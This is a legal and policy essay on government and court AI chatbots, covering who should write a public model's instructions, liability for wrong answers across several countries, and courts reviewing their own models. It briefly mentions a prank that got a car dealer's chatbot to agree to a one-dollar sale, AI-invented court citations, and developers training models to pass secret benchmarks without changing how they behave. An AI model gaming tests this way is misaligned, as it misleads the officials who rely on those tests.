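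A legislature has the best mandate, and amending the statute is more useful than writing instructions for a chatbot. An amendment saying whether night hours count would settle the matter for officials, tribunals and every model at once. A legislature can't keep up with the hundreds of small points that are unsettled at any moment, but for those it could impose a general duty, for example that any public system must mention tribunal rulings against the agency that runs it.

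Judges would write the values for India's model. The proposed national body would have at least twelve members, six of them judges, and the chief justice would nominate most of the others. The electronics and IT ministry would get one seat, and litigants would have no representative. Judges have the independence that ministries lack, but they normally settle a disputed point after hearing both sides. If a committee decides how a chatbot should describe the rule on night hours, it partly decides a carer's case without hearing from the carer. Some Chinese lawyers have a related worry. An expert in Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) argues that judging involves value judgments, so judges, not algorithms, must remain the gatekeepers.

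The evidence that public consultation is a fair way to choose a public model's values is mixed. India's Supreme Court gave people 17 days to comment on 57 regulations. In the United States, comments clearly changed the text of the GSA's AI procurement clause, but the objectors included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia (Will, August 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). People who look after a parent at night don't file comments on procurement clauses, so a consultation on a benefits chatbot would have to find them through carers' groups and advice centres, and show them sample answers like the four above instead of a list of principles.

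The legislature could sensibly set the duty to disclose disputes, while tribunals keep the list of rulings that conflict with agency policy and the agency writes the rest. This keeps the agency from deciding which disputes to mention, where it would be most tempted to favor itself.

### Is a specification a legal rule?

If the agency had no chatbot and sent its helpline staff a memo that said, "Give callers only the agency's reading, and do not mention the tribunals," many lawyers would call that a policy, and the public would have a claim to see it. US freedom of information law requires agencies to make public the staff manuals and instructions that affect a member of the public. In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in Lumba (2011) that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. A line in a chatbot's instructions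 has the same effect as the memo on many more callers, so there seems to be little reason for it to be less public.

The case for requiring consultation is weaker than the case for requiring publication. US agencies must normally invite comments before they make a binding rule, but not before they announce how they interpret an existing one, and "we count only active help" looks like an interpretation. Requiring comments on every edit to a chatbot's instructions would also stop an agency from fixing mistakes quickly. An agency could reasonably publish everything and consult only when a change alters what people learn about their rights.

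Publishing a model's written instructions doesn't show what it learned in training. The American guidance comes closest to addressing this. For a public-facing system, an agency may ask the vendor how the model responds when information is contradictory or open to interpretation, and what its bias tests found, including tests with matched pairs of political questions. The vendor has to give the agency this information but doesn't have to make it public.

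India's draft would require less disclosure. Courts would list their AI systems in a register, with the purposes, impact assessments and audit results of each, but could keep parts of it off the website for reasons of confidentiality or security. They wouldn't have to disclose the systems' instructions or the documents the systems retrieve. Auditors would have to work in-house, because courts couldn't share code, algorithms or datasets with an outside firm for an audit elsewhere.

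Governments do have one good reason to keep test questions secret, which is that a developer who knows them can train a model to pass without otherwise changing how it behaves. This may be why the June draft of the GSA clause didn't require the government to disclose its benchmarks in advance. The usual solution is to publish the criteria and last year's questions. If the criteria are also secret, suppliers will try to guess what passes, and the test will act as a secret specification.

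The published instruction may also be hard to challenge. The carer who asked the chatbot and gave up was never formally refused, so she has nothing to appeal, and she probably doesn't know she was entitled to anything. The American order explicitly creates no right enforceable in court. India's draft has a complaint procedure for people harmed by a banned use of AI, but a one-sided answer isn't banned. The draft does leave other legal remedies open. Probably nobody will contest the instruction unless a carers' association can do so without waiting for a refused claim.

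### Does only the state have the standing to choose?

Somebody has to choose the specification a public model follows, and a company that sells chatbots has no mandate to decide how a country describes its own benefits. Voters elected the legislature that created the benefit. They can remove a government whose agency misinforms carers, but they can't vote out a supplier's board. This argument seems right for an official service, so a court or agency should not leave the choice to its supplier.

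But "the state" in the carer's case is at least three bodies. A legislature wrote 35 hours into the law, an agency read it narrowly, and two tribunals read it broadly. The mandate belongs to the legislature, and the agency's reading doesn't automatically carry it. The US Supreme Court made this explicit in Loper Bright (2024), ruling that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency simply because the text is ambiguous. If a chatbot gives only the agency's reading, that deference returns for everyone whose case never reaches a judge.

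The US Social Security Administration did something similar without AI in the early 1980s, when it refused to apply some appeals court rulings on disability benefits to anyone except the people who had won them. Lawyers noticed because the agency was doing this in formal decisions they could appeal, and the dispute lasted for years. When the agency now accepts that an appeals court has read the law differently, it publishes an "acquiescence ruling" explaining how it will apply that reading in the court's region. If an agency used a chatbot to ignore the tribunals, it could be much harder to notice, since most of the people affected would never get as far as a formal decision.

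Having fewer appeals is also bad for the law itself. Higher courts often take up a question because lower courts disagree about it, and they need real cases to do so. In the invented figures above, there are 50 appeals a year when the model gives the agency's answer and 250 when it describes the dispute. With fewer appeals, fewer tribunals hear the argument about night hours, and the agency's reading may become settled law because hardly anyone tested it.

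A single official reading of the law does have the advantage of treating people equally. Carers with the same hours get the same answer, whether or not they have a lawyer in the family. Ten competing answers would favour people who can tell the good ones from the bad. That is a reason to settle disputes quickly, through a higher court or an amended statute, but it doesn't justify hiding a dispute that is still open.

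The state can have an official specification without being the only body that writes one. A carers' charity needs no mandate to run a chatbot that is openly on the carer's side, just as a lawyer needs none to represent a client. The agency's chatbot can give the official reading, labelled as the agency's, and link to the charity's chatbot, though the agency would have to give up being the only source of an answer.

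## Who pays when the state's model is wrong?

Suppose parliament settles the argument about night hours by amending the statute to count hours on call as care. The woman whose father has dementia now qualifies for her €90 a week. The agency updates its forms but forgets to update the page its chatbot retrieves. When she asks in March, the chatbot replies that she is 11 hours short. A year later another carer tells her that she qualifies. The agency can backdate a claim by only 13 weeks, so she has lost the other 39 weeks' payments, worth €3,510.

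The chatbot could also have erred in her favour. Say she already receives the payment, which carers lose in any week they earn more than €200. The chatbot gives her the old limit of €250. She takes extra shifts, earns €230 a week for 26 weeks, and then gets a letter asking her to repay €2,340.

Courts tend to treat a mistake that deprives a claimant of money parliament meant her to have differently from one that gives her money parliament decided she should not have. In the second case, a judge who let her keep the money would be overriding the statute. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, similarly separates misleading tax guidance that is unduly unfavourable to taxpayers from guidance that is unduly favourable, and finds that they have little recourse after either.

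If the same things happened in four real countries, her position would probably be this:

| Country | She never claimed (€3,510) | She earned too much (€2,340) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Full payment if the benefit's statute covers bad advice; otherwise an uncertain negligence claim | An uncertain negligence claim |
| United States | Usually nothing; Social Security has an exception that may not reach chatbots | Usually nothing; Social Security can waive the debt |
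| United Kingdom | An uncertain negligence claim, or a discretionary payment | The agency may have to waive the debt |
| Germany | Probably all of it | Damages, if an official was careless |

### What Moffatt decided, and for whom

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied within the 90 days, and was still arguing with the airline three months later.

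The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated this as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The link did not excuse the airline either, because a customer has no reason to trust one part of a website more than another. Moffatt received C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

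The carer could prove most of this as easily as Moffatt did. She would have more trouble proving a duty of care, because Rivers derived it from the "commercial relationship" between a company and its customer. The ruling doesn't bind any court, and lawyers disagree about how much weight it deserves. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the ruling an incremental development of the law on automated tools, while Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem only superficially.

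There is a decent argument for extending it to public bodies. The carer cannot take her question to a competing benefits agency, so she depends on the answer more than Moffatt depended on Air Canada's. Canadian governments can also be liable for ordinary carelessness, though not for core policy choices, as the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in Nelson v. Marchi (2021). Leaving a repealed rule on the page a chatbot draws on looks like carelessness, although the decision to run the chatbot looks like policy. But judges are reluctant to hold that a public body takes responsibility for everyone who reads its general information, because nobody can say how many people that is.

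In some schemes, a person misled by a public chatbot would not need to sue. Under the Canada Pension Plan, if somebody is denied a benefit because of erroneous advice, the minister has to put them in the position they would have been in without it. A chatbot's wrong answer fits the term "erroneous advice" well. But the rule only restores benefits to which the person was entitled all along.

### Merrill, Richmond and the school bus driver

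The New York commissioner who said such a case couldn't happen to government was nearly right, at least about the United States.

In *Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court heard a dispute between Idaho farmers and a government-owned insurance corporation. When the farmers applied for insurance, they told the corporation's local agents that 400 of their 460 acres of wheat were reseeded, and the agents told them the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it. The corporation refused to pay because a regulation published seven weeks before the farmers applied excluded reseeded wheat. The justices assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but ruled five to four that the government did not. They reasoned that publication in the Federal Register gives everyone legal notice of a regulation, even people who haven't read it. Justice Jackson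 dissented, objecting that a farmer who kept up with the Register would have no time to plant crops.

The second leading case closely resembles the carer's second mistake. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight was drawing a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. He had a chance to work overtime as a school bus driver, so he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. A specialist there gave him a rule that Congress had replaced four years earlier, along with an out-of-date official form that confirmed it. He lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

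The majority held that he could not have the money, however unfair this was, because the constitution allows Treasury payments only as Congress has authorised. If wrong advice could oblige the Treasury to pay, officials who disliked a cut in benefits could cancel it by telling people that it didn't apply. A negligence claim would also have failed. Sovereign immunity bars suits against the federal government without its consent, and the statute that gives consent for many kinds of negligence excludes misrepresentation.

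It is also hard to hold cities to their mistakes. In the 1980s New York issued a permit for a 31-storey apartment building where the zoning allowed only 19. In 1988 the state's highest court refused to hold the city to its permit, and the developer eventually had to remove the top 12 floors.

Court users are no better protected. American judges are immune from damages for their judicial acts. Answering the public's questions is probably administrative work that this immunity doesn't cover, but a state court generally shares the state's own immunity. A litigant can even lose an appeal by relying on a deadline set by a judge. In Bowles v. Russell (2007), a federal judge gave a prisoner 17 days to file an appeal when the law allowed 14. The prisoner filed on the sixteenth day, and the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the appeal was too late. A litigant who got the same wrong date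 from a court's chatbot would probably do no better.

Congress has made an exception for Social Security. Under a 1989 statute, a person who failed to apply because of misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the agency counts as having applied on the day they were misinformed, if they were eligible by then. That would fully undo the carer's first mistake if a chatbot's answer counts as coming from an employee. She could argue that an employee wrote the page, but the statute's wording fits a phone call much better. The agency's regulations on overpayments refer more broadly to an "official source", so she has a better chance of keeping the money after the second mistake.

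### Britain and Germany

British law offers her two claims. The first, legitimate expectation, lets a court hold a public body to a clear and unqualified promise. In Coughlan (1999), the court stopped a health authority from closing a home it had promised severely disabled residents for life. Judges won't use legitimate expectation to make an agency break a statute, so it cannot get her payments for weeks she never claimed. It can help with the second mistake if the agency can choose whether to recover the debt. In 2023 the High Court ruled that the Department for Work and Pensions had acted unlawfully by refusing to waive an overpayment of about £8,600 after its staff had assured the claimant that she was entitled to the money.

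The other claim is for negligent misstatement, the British counterpart of Moffatt's, and it can succeed against a public body. In Welton (1996), a council had to compensate the owners of a guest house for building work that its inspector had wrongly told them to do. But the inspector had visited the building and given instructions about it. Courts don't usually award damages over a leaflet, and a chatbot's answer to a question about one woman's hours is somewhere between a leaflet and the inspector's instructions.

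If she won, she would not necessarily get the whole €2,340, because damages put a person where they would have been with the right information. She would have stopped at €200 a week and kept the payment, for a total of €290 a week instead of the €230 she was left with. Over 26 weeks, the difference is €1,560. Sums this small are seldom worth a lawsuit. In Britain the realistic route is probably a complaint, since departments can make discretionary payments for maladministration and an ombudsman can recommend them.

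Her position is strongest in Germany, where courts have long required that any information an official gives be correct, clear and complete. If an official carelessly breaches that duty, the state pays the damages under article 34 of the constitution and section 839 of the civil code. A chatbot cannot be careless in the legal sense, but the official who left the old page online or whoever launched the system without testing it can be.

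For the first mistake, she may not need to prove carelessness. Germany's social courts have developed a claim, the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*, that puts a person in the position they would have been in if the benefits office had advised them properly. The office would treat her as having applied in March and pay the full €3,510. Under this claim, the office can only do what the statute permits, so for the second mistake she would have to claim damages instead.

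In Germany, the state pays damages for a wrong judgment only if the judge committed a crime in giving it. If a judge decides a case wrongly because of an AI model's error, the losing party's remedy is therefore an appeal.

### Simple answers to complicated law

The carer's chatbot relied on an out-of-date page, but official tools also mislead people when every page is current. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) examined the automated guidance of all US federal agencies and interviewed officials responsible for the most developed tools. One was Emma, the immigration service's virtual assistant, which had answered more than 35 million inquiries. Another was the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks taxpayers a fixed series of questions before answering.

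Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky found what they call "simplexity", in which an agency presents complicated law as simple without simplifying the law itself. The tools sometimes stated unsettled law as settled, or left out exceptions. Officials had reasons for simplifying. One told them that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content", and usability tests supported this. The alternatives were also poor, since IRS staff answered only 11 per cent of calls in 2021.

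All the officials agreed that users could not legally rely on the answers, and some believed that people didn't rely on them in practice. But at one agency where an official believed this, the tool had no general disclaimer telling users that they could not legally rely on its answers. None of the agencies kept a public archive of old answers, so users could not look up what the tool had told people in the past.

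Cauble describes the consequences of such answers, using examples from Blank and Osofsky's book. A student with a swimming scholarship tells the tax assistant that the whole grant is payment for required services, because her award letter seems to say so. The assistant replies that the grant is taxable, which may be wrong. If she finds out too late to amend her return, having relied on the IRS's own tool won't extend the deadline. In another example, an employee comes away thinking that the cost of a business degree is deductible. The employee would still owe the tax and interest, and possibly a penalty, though having followed official guidance may help avoid the penalty.

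People with good lawyers avoid most of this because their lawyers read the statute, but paying for help doesn't guarantee that protection. When Cauble asked 143 professional tax preparers which sources they would consult on a client's question, 85 mentioned the IRS's informal guidance or its website without prompting.

Blank and Osofsky did their research before agencies offered language models to the public. The tools they studied gave answers that staff had written and approved in advance. A language model can give better answers because it can include the exceptions and ask about the user's circumstances. But the agency no longer knows in advance what its tool will tell people, which makes it harder to decide who should bear the risk.

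Their proposal would let people hold an agency to a statement that is the same for everybody. Where the answer depends on what the user typed, people could use it only as a defence against penalties, partly because users might enter false facts to get the answer they want. The carer typed in her hours, so under this proposal the agency would not be bound. Cauble makes her objection about the tax assistant, but it seems to apply more strongly to a chatbot. An answer that appears to fit a person's circumstances gives them more reason to rely on it. The risk of abuse is also real. In 2023 a man, as a joke, got a car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet for one dollar. Requiring the reliance to be reasonable, as in Moffatt, would rule out a claim like his and leave the carer's intact.

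She would also have to prove what the chatbot told her. Moffatt had a screenshot. A language model may answer the same question differently the next day, so without a record it would be her word against the agency's. The IRS now lets users of its tool download a record, following a recommendation in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) from ACUS, the government's adviser on administrative procedure.

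### What a disclaimer does

Most official chatbots carry a warning that their answers may be wrong. The legal effect of this warning varies a lot between countries. In the United States it changes little, because agencies are rarely liable for wrong answers anyway. Blank and Osofsky still want agencies to state plainly that users can't hold the agency to an answer, so that people know they bear the risk.

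In Britain the warning would probably defeat a claim of legitimate expectation, which requires an unqualified promise. It might not defeat a negligence claim, because a public body's notice excluding liability has to be fair. The House of Lords applied an earlier version of that test to a council in 1989. The council's surveyor had overvalued a house, and the council had told the buyers that it took no responsibility for the valuation. The Lords held that the council could not rely on that disclaimer, partly because ordinary buyers of modest houses had little choice but to trust the survey. A carer who can't afford a lawyer could have just as little choice but to trust the state's model.

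A German authority cannot exclude its constitutional liability with a website disclaimer, though a prominent warning may lead a court to find that the claimant should have checked the information. Under Rivers's reasoning in Moffatt, however, a customer need not compare two parts of an airline's website, so a request to "please check the linked page" should not protect an agency much. Air Canada might have done better with a clear warning or a contract term, but it never gave the tribunal the contract it wanted to rely on.

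### Fines and product liability in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider" of a system, which it defines much as Brazil's Resolution 615 defines a developer. An agency that commissions a chatbot and puts its own logo on it is therefore the chatbot's provider, but usually not the provider of the underlying model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, somebody who adapts a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. Singapore's adaptation of Llama used just over one per cent.

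The heaviest duties, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. A chatbot that assessed the carer's claim would be high-risk, but one that only explained the benefit to her probably would not be. The main duty for that second chatbot is to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

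These duties have also been delayed. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The rules for benefits and courts now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Under the original Act, systems already in use by public authorities had until August 2030 to comply.

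A company that breaches a provider's duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For public authorities, each member state decides whether and how far its regulators can fine them, so the same failure could cost an agency millions in one country and nothing in another. The EU's own institutions face fines of up to €750,000 for most breaches. None of this money goes to the person who got the wrong answer. In 2022 the Commission proposed separate rules to make it easier to claim damages for harm from AI, but it abandoned them in 2025.

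That leaves the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It would not help the carer, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and she has only lost money. It also applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. That can include free products, such as a company's free app, but a benefits agency explaining benefits to claimants is hardly engaged in commercial activity.

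The second reason matters more when a wrong answer leads to physical harm. If a chatbot gives someone fleeing a violent partner the wrong instructions about a protection order and the partner injures them, the victim might have a claim against a company that sold the chatbot. The victim would first have to convince a court that the defect was in the software and not in the information, because information alone doesn't count as a product. If the state built the chatbot and offers it as a public service, the victim probably has no one to claim against under the directive.

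### When there is no supplier

A court that builds its own AI model has no outside supplier to share liability when the model is wrong. Regulation 46 of the Supreme Court of India's draft rules would require every contract with a private AI supplier to include an indemnity, under which the supplier covers the court for harm caused by defects in the system. The contract would also have to divide liability for harm to litigants between the court and the supplier. These requirements apply only to private entities, which the draft defines to exclude anything the government owns, controls or manages. A model that the court built itself, or got from a government institute, would therefore come without an indemnity. An open-weight model would not include one either, because its licence normally provides the model "as is".

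Losing the supplier's indemnity may matter less than it seems. An indemnity protects the court, not the litigant, and pays out only if the court is liable. Where the court is immune, the supplier may never have to pay. Software contracts also often cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees, which can be tiny. At Alaska's rate of 11 cents for 20 questions, 100,000 questions would cost $550, which would not cover one carer's lost benefit.

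Whether a person given a wrong answer is better off when the state runs its own model depends on the country. An American company has no sovereign immunity of its own, so an agency that replaces its supplier also removes the one defendant a claimant could sue without the government's consent, although she would struggle to show that the company owed her a duty. In Germany, the public body that employs a careless official can sometimes avoid paying if the injured person could recover the money from somebody else. That is harder to argue when there is no supplier, so a German claimant may be slightly better off if the state runs its own model.

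Under India's draft, an officer who uses AI would remain exclusively accountable for the decision and could not plead that the system hallucinated. That works for a judge who signs a ruling, but it doesn't help someone who followed a court chatbot's wrong advice about a deadline, because no officer made a decision.

### Would paying make the state careful?

The usual argument is that whoever can prevent a mistake should pay for it, because otherwise they have no reason to prevent it. In the carer's case, suppose the out-of-date page misleads 100 carers a year into not claiming €3,510 each, a total loss of €351,000. A clerk who keeps the chatbot's pages current would cost €60,000 and prevent half of that loss.

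If the agency never pays for its mistakes, it loses money by hiring the clerk, because it spends €60,000 and also pays out €175,500 in benefits that it would otherwise have kept. If it must compensate all 100 carers, it no longer gains from its mistakes, but it still saves nothing by preventing them. It pays €351,000 either way, as benefits or as compensation, and the clerk is an extra cost. Only interest, legal fees and the work of handling claims can make the clerk worth hiring. If only 20 of the 100 carers discover the mistake, the agency keeps €280,800 even under full liability.

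The argument works better for the second mistake. If the agency must pay damages of €1,560 to each of 100 carers, it faces a new cost of €156,000. A clerk who costs €60,000 and prevents half of those damages saves it €78,000. Liability would therefore make an agency most careful about the errors for which judges are most reluctant to impose it, since the carer is asking for financial help that the statute denied her.

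Agencies also don't respond to costs the way companies do. The US government usually pays court judgments against it from a general fund that Congress set up for the purpose, so an agency's own budget may not suffer, and the official who skipped the check loses nothing either way.

The U.S. Supreme Court raised a different objection in Richmond, that liability might produce "not more reliable advice, but less advice". Agencies would tell people less, and those who can't afford private advice would lose most. This is plausible. Reporters who looked at Air Canada's website a few days after the ruling found no chatbot there, though the airline may have had other reasons for removing it. But Germany's benefits offices have a statutory duty to advise people, so they cannot escape liability by not giving advice. The U.S. Social Security Administration also kept answering questions after 1989, when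 Congress made it bear the cost of some of its misinformation.

Liability gives people a reason to report a mistake and the agency a reason to read the report. New York faced no legal consequences for its business chatbot and kept it online for almost two years after journalists exposed its errors. When Moffatt complained to Air Canada in February 2023 and attached the screenshot, an employee admitted within three days that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so that the airline could correct it. The tribunal ruled a year later.

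## Can the state judge the errors of its own model?

When Air Canada rejected Moffatt's claim, a tribunal with no ties to the airline decided the dispute. But a tenant who thinks a court's model harmed her case may have to take her complaint to that same court. The old legal objection to this is that no one may be a judge in their own cause.

### The rule and the tests for bias

In 1610 the English judge Sir Edward Coke applied the rule that no one may judge their own case to London's College of Physicians, which fined unlicensed doctors and kept half of each fine. The rule does not require proof that the judge cheated. In Dimes v Grand Junction Canal (1852), the House of Lords set aside decrees by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. None of the Lords believed that the shares had influenced him.

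English judges must still stand down automatically if they have a financial interest in the result. For other connections, the test since Porter v Magill (2001) is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the judge was in fact biased, and then whether there was reason to doubt their impartiality.

The American case of Ward v. Monroeville (1972) is closer to the position of a court with its own model. An Ohio mayor, sitting as judge in the village court, fined a driver for traffic offences. The mayor kept none of the money, but in some years fines and fees made up about half of the village's income. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was too much of a temptation for somebody responsible for the village's budget, so the village's stake was enough to break the rule.

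### The argument and its premises

Applied to a court's model, the argument runs like this:

1. The court made the model, or had it made under its own name.
2. The complaint is that the model made a mistake.
3. The court has a stake in whether it did.
4. Nobody with a stake in a question should decide it.
5. So the court should not decide the complaint.

The claim that "the court" made the model is often only partly true. A district judge who receives a complaint about a national system has usually had no part in building it, and may dislike it. At Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, by contrast, a staff group under the court's presidency develops the AI projects, and only eleven justices are available to hear a case about them. The claim is more accurate for smaller, more senior courts.

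Many complaints also don't require anyone to judge the model. In the eviction case, the court's summary left out the tenant's broken heating. An appeal judge can read her letter, see that she mentioned the heating, and decide whether it changes the result. It doesn't matter whether a model or a clerk missed it. But if she says that the model regularly skips handwritten pages and asks for its records, or that the court's chatbot gave her the wrong deadline, the court has to judge whether its own product is reliable.

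Money is probably the smallest part of the court's stake, since courts rarely pay compensation and the treasury usually covers it when they do. The consequences for other cases matter more. Suppose a court's model has summarised 40,000 files, 2 per cent of which contain handwritten letters, and a tenant claims that it mishandled hers. If she is right, 800 rulings need another look. At half a day each, that is 400 working days, or nearly two years of one judge's time. A judge who finds that the tenant is mistaken spares the court this work. The judge who signed the ruling in her case without opening the file also has a personal reason to find her mistaken.

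The claim that nobody with a stake should ever decide is too strong. In many countries, a judge accused of bias decides first whether to stand down. Agencies routinely reconsider their own decisions. In Withrow v. Larkin (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a medical board to investigate a doctor and then rule on the same charges. A stake is therefore a reason to find a different judge, but the strength of that reason depends on the size of the stake and on who else is available.

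### Courts already correct their own judges

The most natural reply is that the judiciary already reviews its own mistakes through appeals, and few people think appeal judges routinely protect their colleagues.

Indian courts have recently shown that they will expose embarrassing errors involving AI. In December 2024, a tax tribunal in Bengaluru recalled its own order in a 669-crore-rupee dispute after discovering that the order relied on judgments ChatGPT had invented, according to National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026). In early 2026, India's Supreme Court took up an Andhra Pradesh trial court's order that cited four fabricated judgments, and treated the citations as misconduct rather than a mere error. The Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) reports that in July the Court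 found six more fabricated judgments in an order of the National Company Law Tribunal.

These are good examples of self-correction, but easy ones. The model belonged to an American company, and in the two cases that reached the Supreme Court, the Court was judging someone else's mistake. An invented judgment is also the simplest AI error to prove, because anyone can search for it and see that it doesn't exist. To prove that an AI summary left something out, the losing party has to know that a model wrote it and compare it with the file. India's draft rules would help by requiring courts to tell the parties when an AI tool materially assists in handling their case.

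Appeals also deal with one case at a time. If 5 per cent of those 800 tenants appeal, 40 appeals arrive over a year or two, and different judges hear them. Each judge sees one odd omission and corrects one ruling, but the model stays the same. Somebody has to compare the 40 cases to see the pattern, and ordinarily only the court has all of them.

In American law, a later appeal doesn't cure the bias of the first judge, at least where the judge's stake is as direct as it was in Ward. The village argued that the driver could have had a completely new trial in a higher court, but the justices answered that the driver was entitled to a neutral judge at the first trial. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court and the Supreme Court of India have no court above them to hear an appeal about the systems they use.

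### When no other judge exists

Under the rule of necessity, a judge with a stake in a case may hear it if nobody else can. The rule goes back at least to Dimes, where the Lords threw out Lord Chancellor Cottenham's decrees but let one of his orders stand, because the appeal could not go ahead without it and nobody else had the power to make it. In United States v. Will (1980), federal judges sued over pay rises that Congress had cancelled. Every federal judge had a stake, so the Supreme Court heard the case anyway. The judges won for two of the four years in dispute.

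The Supreme Court of India's draft would keep the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct in force for judges who use AI. Under those principles, judges should stand down if a reasonable observer might doubt their impartiality, unless no other tribunal can hear the case.

Below the top court, necessity is rarely a good excuse for a court to hear a complaint about its own model. India has 25 High Courts, and one could hear a complaint about another's system. Even within one court, a judge who never used the system could take the complaint. If a rule sends the complaint to the court that ran the model when someone else could have heard it, the rule's drafters created the necessity.

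The exception does apply to the highest court, but it only allows the justices to decide the case. It doesn't justify making the court the only body that holds the model's records or tests its accuracy. An outsider could do both without deciding the case.

### Vermeule's case against the rule

In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, a 2012 article in the Yale Law Journal, Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule calls the rule that no one should judge their own case a misleading half-truth. Constitutions routinely let institutions do so, often for good reasons. Legislators vote on their own pay, for example, and the alternative is to let someone else control their income. Vermeule sees impartiality as one good among several, and pursuing it can reduce an institution's expertise, independence or energy.

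Outside oversight of a court's model could cause three problems. Outsiders know less about how the model works and need longer to find out. If the outsider is a ministry, its power to suspend the judges' software also gives it power over the judges. This is a serious worry after Poland, where a minister built the system that assigns cases. And a court that has to report every error to outsiders may stop looking for errors.

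This is a strong argument against a flat ban, but Vermeule's own method is to weigh the drawbacks in each setting, and they vary with the task. The people who built the model are best placed to find out why it skips handwritten pages and to repair it. Deciding whether the tenant deserves a new hearing takes no technical knowledge, so a judge from elsewhere is at no disadvantage. Measuring how often the model fails takes some technical knowledge, but less than repairing it. New York's auditors, who had no part in building the city's chatbot, needed little more than its logs and some arithmetic to show that the city had overstated the chatbot's accuracy.

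Judicial independence is a reason to keep ministers from reviewing a court's model, but it doesn't rule out review by a panel of judges from another region, or by a university that only measures the model's error rates and cannot switch it off.

### When the reviewer uses the same model

Appeals work partly because the second judge reads the case afresh. This changes if both judges read it through the same software.

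Suppose, using invented figures, that a model makes 500 errors that matter. An independent reviewer who catches 80 per cent of them misses 100. A second reviewer is just as skilled and honest, but relies on the same model and shares its blind spot on half of the errors. This reviewer catches none of those 250 and 80 per cent of the other 250, and so misses 300 errors, three times as many as the first.

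If the reviewer shares the model's blind spot on a fraction *s* of 500 errors and catches a fraction *c* of the rest, the reviewer misses 500 × (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)) errors.

| Who reviews the 500 errors | Errors missed |
| --- | --- |
| One independent reviewer who catches 80% | 100 |
| Two such reviewers, one after the other | 20 |
| One reviewer who shares the blind spot on a tenth | 140 |
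| One reviewer who shares the blind spot on half | 300 |
| The same, but catching 90% of the rest | 275 |
| Two reviewers who both share the blind spot on half | 260 |

More skill and more layers of review do little once the blind spot is large. If the reviewers are independent, adding a second one removes 80 of the 100 remaining errors. If they use the same model and half of all errors fall in their shared blind spot, adding a second one removes 40 of the 300 remaining errors. Reducing the shared blind spot from half of all errors to a tenth removes 160 of those 300.

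Assuming that a reviewer catches none of the shared errors is pessimistic, because a judge who reads the summary and then opens the file will catch some of them. Human reviewers also share blind spots with the people they review, especially if they went to the same law schools and read the same textbooks. Nobody has measured what fraction of errors are shared in a court.

Another company's model would still share some of the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models both failed a question in one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so 500 errors might become 100, but the fraction that two models share could stay the same or rise.

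Courts have good financial reasons to share AI tools. Brazil's National Council of Justice discourages duplicate tools, and India's draft has its committees develop "shared platforms". But sharing also makes it likely that a trial judge and an appeal judge will have the same summariser. Similarly, if a tenant writes by hand to complain that a model ignores handwriting, the complaints office could miss her complaint because it uses the same model to read her letter.

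### What India, Brazil and the European Union provide

India's draft covers complaints in the most detail. Under regulation 52, a party harmed by a prohibited use of AI can apply to the court where the system "was or is being used", which hears the party and makes whatever order it thinks fit. The prohibited uses include risk scoring but not summarising files, so the tenant whose heating was left out of the summary could not use this procedure.

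The university in Jodhpur calls the arrangement a "structural conflict of interest". It also objects that people harmed by permitted uses cannot complain, for example when nobody checked a machine translation of a judgment, and that the draft provides no appeal against the court's answer. It wants a higher court to hear complaints about a breach of any of the regulations.

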